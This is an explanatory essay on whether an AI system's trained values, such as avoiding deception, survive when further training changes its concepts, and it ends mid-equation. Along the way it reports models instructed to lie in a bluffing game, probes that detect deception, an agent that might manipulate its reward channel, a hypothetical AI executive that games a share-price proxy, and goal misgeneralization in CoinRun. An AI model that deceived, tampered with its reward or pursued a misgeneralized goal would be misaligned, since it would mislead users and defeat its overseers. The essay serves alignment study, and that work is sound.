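# How an AI System's Learned Values Carry Over When Its Concepts Change

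## What it means for a learned value to rest on a concept

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable constants called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights. Developers use the same procedure to give AI systems values as well as skills, so that a chatbot will, for example, answer honestly or refuse to help build a weapon. A value, for an AI system, is a lasting disposition to favour some acts or outcomes over others. Testing for a value means checking what the system does as well as what it says.

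A system disposed to avoid deception has to sort the things it could say into deceptive ones and others, and it learned how from examples. The category of deceptive statements, together with whatever the system infers about its members, is a concept. Developers keep training their systems after release, which can change the category's boundaries, split it, or change how the network stores it. Which of these happens makes a good deal of difference to what the old disposition then applies to.

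### Where the concepts and values come from

Training starts with pretraining. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After enough text, the weights hold grammar, many facts, and the concepts people use when they write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company's description of a model it released in June 2026, lists the training data as public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

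Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which an assistant admits what it does not know. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. These later stages, together called post-training, used to be small compared with pretraining, but that has changed. *Composer 1.5*, an announcement from the coding-tool maker Cursor, reports that post-training used more computing power than pretraining the base model.

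So the concept of deception probably comes mostly from pretraining, and the disposition to avoid it mostly from later training. Askell and Carlsmith assume something similar in *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because human text is such a large part of its training.

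### Reading a concept from the network's numbers

As the network processes a sentence it computes, at every layer and every word, a list of numbers called an activation. A property of the input that these numbers represent is a feature. Features often correspond to directions: lines in the space of activations along which the property increases or decreases. To look for one, researchers collect activations for examples whose labels they know and fit a simple classifier, a probe. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the standard form:

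P(y = true | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w and b are the numbers the researchers fit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w gives the direction. A probe is one kind of readout, which is anything that turns a represented feature into a decision. The network also has readouts of its own. A good probe proves that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

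Deception is readable in this way, at least in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason at length. They then repeatedly removed the directions they had found and looked for more, counting about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Those models therefore have no single "deception direction", and later training could move some of these directions while leaving the rest where they were.

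A probe also learns whatever separates its examples, which may differ from what its makers intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several methods of fitting probes. One uses true and false statements, another uses the same true statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and a third uses only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no. The resulting probes may not detect the same property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates the problem in a controlled game. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer and the expected answer coincide in every example. A truth probe and an expected-answer probe then fit the data equally well, and researchers can distinguish them only on cases where the two answers differ.

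The same ambiguity applies to the system. If every deceptive example in its training was also a false statement, it could have learned to avoid either deception or false statements.

### What changes after release

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a model and then deploying it as a static artifact that gains nothing from use. Each set of weights is static, but the product often changes while keeping the same name.

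The least invasive way to change a model's behavior without changing its weights is to revise its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it found that their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Anthropic largely fixed this by revising the system prompt, and left the training fix to later releases.

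Composer 2.5, from May 2026, starts from the same openly available checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the extra training also changed the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. Other updates add knowledge through continual pretraining, which is more next-word prediction on new documents, or add skills by fine-tuning on new tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, point out that lists of such stages mix two kinds of change. Continual pretraining changes the data, while alignment training (post-training aimed at values and conduct) changes the objective, so a before-and-after comparison across both cannot show which one caused a loss.

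Some AI systems now learn from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that collects billions of tokens (word-pieces) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model. Each round takes about five hours. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains a model directly on users' follow-up messages and can adapt it to one person.

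Feedback of this kind leaves unclear how broadly it applies, a central problem in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026). If a user complains that the system never bluffs at poker, the complaint supports bluffing in poker. It might also support bluffing in games generally, or a more relaxed attitude to false statements, and the message alone does not settle which. Every update also turns earlier test results into weaker evidence about the updated system, because the benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to weights that are no longer running. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification".

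### Four changes in a system that avoids deception

Developers might train a system to avoid deception, mostly with examples of plain lies. Later training on law, psychology and games could teach it finer distinctions. For example, a car seller who is asked "Has it been in an accident?" and replies "It passed inspection last month" may mislead the buyer with a true statement. A poker player who bluffs says or signals something false, but to people who agreed to play a game that allows bluffing.

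People define deception differently. For Askell and Carlsmith, it means trying to create false beliefs that someone has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. This covers the car seller's "technically true" reply but not speech that both sides know to be a performance. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, likewise excuses false statements in the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed to them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and deliberately excludes misleading truths. A developer who says that a system "avoids deception" has chosen one of these definitions, perhaps without noticing.

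**The same concept, encoded differently.** Further training may rearrange a system's activations without changing what the system counts as deceptive. In the simplest case, training rotates every activation x into Rx and rotates the network's own readout from w to Rw. A rotation preserves the dot product of two vectors, so (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x, and the system makes the same decisions as before. But a frozen probe that still uses the old w now computes w · Rx, which may be close to noise, and someone relying on that probe could conclude that the system has lost its concept of deception. Refitting the probe would recover the concept. How often this representational drift happens in practice has to be measured.

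**The concept's boundary moved.** The system behaves differently only in borderline cases. It now treats the car seller's reply as deceptive and the poker bluff as acceptable, but it treats plain lies as it always did. Its judgments change along with its behaviour. When asked whether the seller's reply is deceptive, it now says yes instead of no. Inside the network, activations for misleading truths are further along the deception directions than before, or the network has started to combine separate features for falsehood and consent.

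Small models already have some of what is needed to draw such distinctions. In *Rift* (2026), researchers told models to win a bluffing game by making the user believe something false, and let them invent the lie. One model lied on 24 of 35 facts it knew, another on 11 of 35. An internal score perfectly separated these lies from the answers the same models gave about the same facts when told to help a teammate. The instructions also differed, so some of the gap may come from the instruction rather than the lie. *Rift* also counts the bluff as deception, but under the constitution's definition it would not be deception if the user had knowingly joined the game.

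If a system behaves differently in edge cases after an update, the boundary of its concept may have moved, or it may never have been where the developer thought. If the original examples were all plain lies, the system may have been avoiding only falsehood from the start, with no settled disposition about statements that are true but misleading. Its behavior after the update is then the first evidence of where the boundary was. Developers can distinguish these two cases only if they tested edge cases before the update.

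**A belief involving the concept changed.** Suppose the system refuses to bluff in an unfamiliar card game because it believes the players have not agreed to bluffing. It then learns that the rules allow bluffing, and starts to bluff. Its belief about the players' consent has changed, but its concept of deception and its aversion to deception have not. The sign of this in behaviour is that the system should refuse again if told that these particular players have ruled out bluffing. In the network, the activations that represent the rule are different, while the step from "no consent" to "deceptive" is the same.

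Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A system that has learned a false claim can repeat it in good faith, and an observer who checks its statements only against the facts will wrongly conclude that it has become less honest. Establishing what a model believes is hard in general, as *Telling FIBS* concedes. One of its working criteria for belief is that the model predicts a body of training text well and could do so only if it had internalised the claim.

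**The value itself changed.** Here the system still judges the same things to be deceptive, but it deceives more often. A probe for deception, refitted if necessary, responds as strongly as before when the system lies, but the network's own readout now gives the feature a different weight when choosing an answer. Training can cause this unintentionally if deceptive answers earn high reward.

In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether a model's values or its concepts have changed. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits to users' code and asking more clarifying questions instead. They traced this to the reward, which never penalised the model for code it had not written, and changed the reward. On their account, the model's values had changed so that it preferred asking to risking a bad edit. But the edit rate would also have fallen if the model's concept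 of an ambiguous request had widened to cover more requests. One could test this by having the model label requests as clear or ambiguous and comparing the labels with when it asks questions. The test is imperfect because training also shapes what a model says about its categories.

### Why teaching facts can move values

Much of the older theory of artificial agents represents beliefs and values separately. The agent picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) U(o), summed over possible outcomes o. Here P represents the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, and U, the utility function, represents what its designer wants. New evidence changes P but not U. However, U can still fail if the agent's new model of the world no longer contains the things U is defined in terms of, which is called an ontological crisis.

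A language model has no separate U. Its knowledge, concepts and dispositions are all stored in one set of weights, θ, which every update changes. Let L be the error that some new training reduces, for example on documents about card games, and let v measure a value, such as how likely the system is to answer honestly when lying would benefit it. A small training step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with each weight. To a first approximation, v then changes by −η ∇v · ∇L. This is zero only if ∇v and ∇L are at right angles, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure. The change can also have either sign, so learning about card games could make the system more honest or less.

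In image recognition, researchers can often keep the part of a network that represents the picture and retrain only the part that solves the task. Korte and colleagues observe that the two are not separable in the same way in language. Askell and Carlsmith report, as Anthropic's current understanding, that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's sense of what it is. They give a hypothetical example, without measurements, in which a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

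Researchers have measured how updating some of the facts a model has learned affects others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updated an 8-billion-weight model with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and repeatedly tested it on facts that had stayed the same. One method trained the model on the new facts while pulling it towards its own earlier answers, but the model's score on the unchanged facts still fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reinforcement learning method, the model learned the changed facts without that damage, so the effect on other facts depends on the training method as well as on the weights being shared.

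## Goals whose terms stop applying in a better model of the world

An agent that keeps its utility function separate from its beliefs can still have an ontological crisis if it adopts a better model of the world that leaves out the things the function scores. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way for the agent to recover.

His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. Its programmers then replace the model with a quantum one, which may not refer to atoms at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can't work out how good any state is.

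Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because programmers care about what the agent does to the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

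### Translating utility from one model to another

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ holds the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, holds the probability of each reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have the same actions and sensors but may have different numbers of states.

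To carry utility across, the agent needs a map φ from new states back to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to several old states. If φ(t | s) is the weight that new state s gives to old state t, the new utility function is

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are nearly identical, φ should nearly match them state for state. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old table and translating the result back. This prediction should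 be close to the new model's.

He measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), added up over the columns of each table. It is zero when P and Q agree, and infinite if Q gives no probability to something that can happen under P. The agent picks the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the table sizes incompatible, but de Blanc's prose describes this version.)

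De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps, and it stopped at several different maps that no small step could improve. The second column below gives the best map from ten runs. The third gives the utilities that this map produces from the agent's goal, and the last gives the utilities it produces from a different goal, in which the four original squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

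| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "further right is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (weight 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

So the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the second goal, the map also gives the middle square a sensible value between those of its neighbours. The map would work less well if the new model split each old square into ten positions that all mapped to it with certainty. The last ten positions would then have the same utility, and the agent would have no reason to go beyond the first of them.

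The sensor readings largely determine φ here. If φ sent new square 4 to the old right-hand end, the old model would predict a "right end" reading where the new one rules it out, and the divergence would be infinite. Predictions about movement fit less well. A step right from the middle square always leads to square 4, but the prediction that goes through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 about 0.50. This poor fit does no harm because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can see.

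The method is less reassuring when the sensors can't detect a difference that matters. Suppose an agent's old model has two kinds of statement, honest (utility 1) and deceptive (utility 0). Its only sensor is a fact-checker that passes 95% of honest statements and 5% of deceptive ones. Its new model adds misleading truths, which the fact-checker also passes 95% of the time. Leaving actions aside, let p be the weight that φ puts on "honest" for a misleading truth. The old model then predicts a pass rate of 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), which matches the new model's 0.95 only if p = 1. Misleading truths therefore get utility 1, the same as honest statements.

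If a survey of listeners replaces the fact-checker, it might find that 10% of honest statements, 90% of deceptive ones and 70% of misleading truths left the listener with a false belief. The best fit then solves 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.7, so p = 0.25 and a misleading truth has utility 0.25. The statements and the original goal are the same in both cases. De Blanc's method transfers utility according to how similarly states behave in the agent's predictions, and that similarity may not be why anyone valued the states.

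De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the sensors or actions change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one early commenter thought the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was at best premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which model comes first. His formula partly deals with this by comparing the models in both directions, but he doesn't argue in the paper for this measure over others.

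### An agent that keeps its first model

A standard Bayesian agent doesn't have ontological crises, because its utility function scores outcomes described in the same terms as its hypotheses. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every hypothesis it can consider. Evidence shifts probability between these hypotheses but can't add a new one. If the hypotheses are rich enough, the agent will describe new physics in its old terms, perhaps as an elaborate arrangement of classical atoms that reproduces the results of quantum experiments. If they aren't, its predictions will get worse, but its utility function will still apply.

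This is correct for agents built that way, and de Blanc suggests something similar for practice. A programmer would write the utility function for one comprehensible ontology, and the method would then translate it into many others before anyone turns the agent on.

But a utility function can keep producing numbers that no longer measure what the designer intended. The temperature agent would look for moving atoms inside its elaborate arrangement, and what it found might have little to do with heat. It would have no reason to stop and check, because it treats the change of physics as an ordinary update. If the agent couldn't evaluate anything, the problem would at least be obvious. The objection is also weaker for trained neural networks, because nobody writes down a fixed list of hypotheses for them and training reshapes their categories.

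### Concepts as bundles of features

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, and Rebecca Gorman see a change of physics as an extreme case of something common. They start from the claim that almost all concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so people could define death as the heart stopping. Heart surgery separated these features, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

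Armstrong and Gorman use four terms:

- Model splintering is when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down on moving to another.
- Value splintering is when a value function, reward function, goal or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering.
- Concept extrapolation is extending a feature or concept from one world model to another. The primer adds that the extension should be safe and preserve as much of the meaning as possible.
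- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation where the concept is itself a value, preference, reward function or goal.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes a continuum from painting a car a new colour, which obviously leaves it a car, to changes of ontology where it's unclear what to do. Concepts also differ in how many reasonable extensions they have. Energy has a recognisable successor in relativity, while temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth. The ancient element of fire has no real successor in modern physics, although predictions from the old theory, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink, still hold.

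Putting all these cases on one scale hides whether the inputs or the system's categories changed, which matters for prevention. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog because the input is new, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Retraining can change a system's categories while the world stays the same. Engineers would monitor the inputs to catch the first problem and examine the update to catch the second. Once either has happened, someone still has to decide how the old goal extends to the new cases.

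Armstrong gives honour as an example of a value that has already splintered. It has meant reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a right to precedence and a duty of vengeance, and people in honour cultures would have felt these were a single thing. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, a modern owner would have to decide which of these the machine should pursue.

In another of his examples, a company trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions, judged by the share price. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes. The shares are worthless, but the shareholders own the only such bears in existence, which bring them companionship and status, as the AI planned. The link between share price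 and benefit to shareholders has splintered, though one could try to measure the benefit in some other way. Moral judgments have also splintered, and this is harder to fix, because most people have never considered whether it is acceptable to make such creatures and have no settled view that the AI could have learned.

Let R be a reward function for the old situations, and let q be the operation of ignoring any newly discovered features. A new reward function R* extends R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every situation e in the old domain. The reward has splintered if several reasonably simple extensions disagree about new situations. The extensions must be reasonably simple because contrived ones that disagree always exist. For a system trained only on plain lies, "penalise falsehoods" and "penalise creating false beliefs" both extend the old reward, but they disagree about true statements that mislead.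 Whether concepts inside real networks splinter in this way is an empirical question.

### Generating several extensions and looking for disagreement

In Armstrong's proposed procedure, the system itself generates several extensions of the old concept that all fit the labelled data, then looks for new situations where they give different results. In those situations, it acts cautiously or asks a person.

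Unlabeled new data can help with the first step. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and the two always match in training. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any stroke of any digit. The useful candidates are "top" and "bottom" if the new images include a zero above a one, but they are different if the new images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

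Acting cautiously means choosing an action that does tolerably well on every candidate. The choice can depend on how the candidates' scores are combined. Suppose one action scores 100 on the first candidate and 0.5 on the second, while another scores 8 on both. The first action has the higher plain average, at 50.25 against 8. Adding the logarithms of the scores, which Armstrong mentions as one option, puts the second action ahead, at about 4.2 against 3.9, because a very low score on either candidate greatly reduces the total. He calls conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method.

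In CoinRun, a simple platform game that became the standard test, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

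More varied training largely fixes this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. So developers may need only a few examples that separate the two goals, if they know in advance which goals to separate.

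Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that knowledge in *CoinRun*. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), first learned from ordinary levels with the coin on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, receiving no reward and saving images from the first 50 time-steps. It used these images to produce two reward functions that fitted the original data, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For a second agent, a human picked the correct function by choosing between two images, one typical of each. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

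| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right reaches the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard agent beat that baseline by about 4 percentage points, the prudent agent by about 10 and the agent with human help by about 16. In one level, the agent with human help turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is decent evidence that the procedure can work when there are two plausible goals and a person can tell them apart from a picture. However, ACE is proprietary and its developers ran the test. The agent with human help had also practised on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent had not, though only for 100,000 steps, compared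 with 200 million in standard training.

There is independent evidence from image classification, where researchers train diverse ensembles. These are groups of classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled ones. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied the two leading methods, D-BAT and DivDis. For K classifiers h₁ to h_K, both minimise

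Σᵢ L(hᵢ) + α/(K(K − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ A(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where L is a classifier's error on the labelled data, A measures how far two classifiers agree on the unlabelled data, and α sets the importance of disagreeing. The methods define A differently. In a yes-or-no task, D-BAT pushes a second classifier to contradict the first on every unlabelled image, while DivDis pushes the two to be statistically independent, so that they differ on about half.

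In one experiment, every labelled image paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. D-BAT worked best when the unlabelled images always reversed this pairing, and DivDis worked best when the pairing was random. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points away from these ideal mixtures, and there may be little control over which mixture a system encounters in use. On other image sets, using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Using more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results.

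Benoit and colleagues assumed that an oracle would pick the best classifier from each ensemble, so these losses all come from failing to generate a good candidate. This fits Armstrong's view in AXRP that getting the right extension among the candidates is harder than choosing it. He regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems.

### Whether past data can decide

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a more basic problem. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. The evidence fits two extensions of that goal equally well, "always high" and "high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that". The blockchain keeps getting longer, so the world is always entering a new state. Caution doesn't help, because the two extensions are opposites once the blockchain reaches that length. If one gives an outcome the value X and the other −X,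 the average is zero and the agent is indifferent to everything.

Armstrong replied that if the person really wanted the balance to fall later, their words or actions should show some trace of it. He added that other human values don't suddenly reverse for no reason, and that most people would reject such a reversal if asked. He also expects odd extensions to cancel out. If the person stops caring in one extension, the value is 0, and if they care twice as much in another, it is 2X, so the average is X again. Filan asked why those two extensions would be equally likely, unless someone just stipulated it.

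Filan seems to be right about the narrow point, because each of Armstrong's replies, though sensible, depends on something beyond past examples of the value, such as a preference for simplicity or people's views about how their values should behave. Armstrong himself compares the difficulty to the problem of induction in science, where the evidence also fits endless strange hypotheses.

Benoit and colleagues prove a version of the objection for diverse ensembles. With N unlabelled cases and two possible labels, there are always 2N − 1 classifiers that fit the training data, of which any two agree on at most half the unlabelled cases and none is right on more than half. For example, suppose two new statements are both deceptive. One classifier calls only the first deceptive, another only the second, and a third neither. Each pair agrees on at most one statement, and no classifier gets more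 than one right. Diversity alone therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy than chance, so the training method has to favour the right sort of candidate.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of statistical models. Two models can agree on every observed attribute and disagree on others, unless some structural assumption links the unobserved attributes to the observed ones. Examples that vary only in certain directions can still fix the part of a concept that lies in those directions, up to a change of scale and origin. Proposals for the missing assumption include favouring categories that many different world models would share, and using human concepts as the reference.

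The usual defence of the procedure is that a system can detect a disagreement without knowing which side is right. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced D-BAT, gives some evidence for this. In one comparison, D-BAT and ordinary ensembles had similar test accuracy, around 99%, but only the D-BAT ensembles were properly uncertain about points far from the boundary between the classes. They were also less confident on unfamiliar data.

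But a system can only detect disagreements among the candidates it has generated. If none of them represents what the listener ends up believing, they may all classify a misleading truth as honest, and the system won't ask. If the system admits every candidate that fits the data, including ones like Filan's, it will find disagreement everywhere. Armstrong accepts that splintering in this sense happens all the time, and says that only the useful and acceptable extensions matter. So detecting disagreement also requires assumptions about which extensions are worth considering, though weaker ones than choosing the right extension would require. And when the system does ask, people may not have an answer yet, as with the teddy bears.

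## How concepts split, merge and sharpen inside a neural network

Armstrong's cases of splintering, such as death and honour, come from human history. Researchers compare a neural network's activations before and after further training to find out whether its concepts splinter in a similar way. Probes are of limited use for this because they need labelled examples, and nobody will have labels if training has divided deception into unexpected categories.

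### Finding features without labels

Networks appear to represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that represent these features have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. This interference is manageable if only a few features are present in any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on superposition.

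A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for these directions without labels. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + b′

The matrix E turns the activation into a long list of numbers, f, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Each position in the list is a latent. The matrix D holds one direction per latent. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number in f, gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

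‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and λ sets the price of using latents. The squared error rewards accuracy, and the penalty keeps the number of active latents small. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a name.

Fitting a new autoencoder to each checkpoint makes comparison difficult. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out, separate dictionaries number their latents differently, and two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints produce activations x₁ and x₂ for the same text. Then

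f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

The list f is common to both, but each latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one checkpoint's activations, its direction for the other should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

rᵢ = ‖d₂ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it is specific to the later one, and a value around 0.5 means it is shared. For example, lengths of 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.9 at the later one give 1.9 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.95. The norm doesn't measure direction, so a shared latent may still have rotated between checkpoints.

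A crosscoder can also misidentify which latents are new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with the version trained for chat. They found that the sparsity penalty could shrink a latent's base-model direction to zero even though the base model had the feature in a weaker form. The crosscoder could also use two latents for one feature. Some pairs of latents pointed in the same direction, but their norms made one appear to belong only to the base model and the other only to the chat model. Anyone relying on the norms would wrongly conclude that chat training had deleted one concept and created another.

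To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues took each apparently new latent and found the multiple of its direction that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's activations. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only failed this test. A crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text did much better. The researchers ranked its top latents by relative norm, added each half separately to the base model's activations, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Early in a reply, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

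Other designs don't use the norm. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model from the start. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) models only the difference fine-tuning makes, so every feature it finds reflects a change.

### Concepts that keep changing after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders with 16,384 latents to study how models learn grammar during pretraining. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level until 286 billion.

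For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they switched a latent off. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect, and relied on that share rather than the relative decoder norm.

| What the latent responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
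| The word-piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied mostly on detectors for particular word-pieces. Later it relied more on grammatical categories, and new ones kept appearing after accuracy had stopped improving. Steady test scores are therefore weak evidence that a system's concepts have stopped changing.

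The names of the latents are less certain than the shift itself, because people chose them by reading examples. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with an older language model in which readers found patterns about as often in example sets for random directions (82%) as in those for real coordinates (80%). Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects with a gradient-based approximation, and they acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints could influence the findings.

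They found that training merged some categories across languages in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, and left others separate. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. By 341 billion tokens, after a slight dip, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those written in the Latin script. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly detectors for punctuation and brackets.

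A model's output can also change when its concepts haven't. The model's last step multiplies an activation h by a readout vector w to get a logit, its raw score for a possible next word. He and colleagues write the change in this score between two checkpoints as

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

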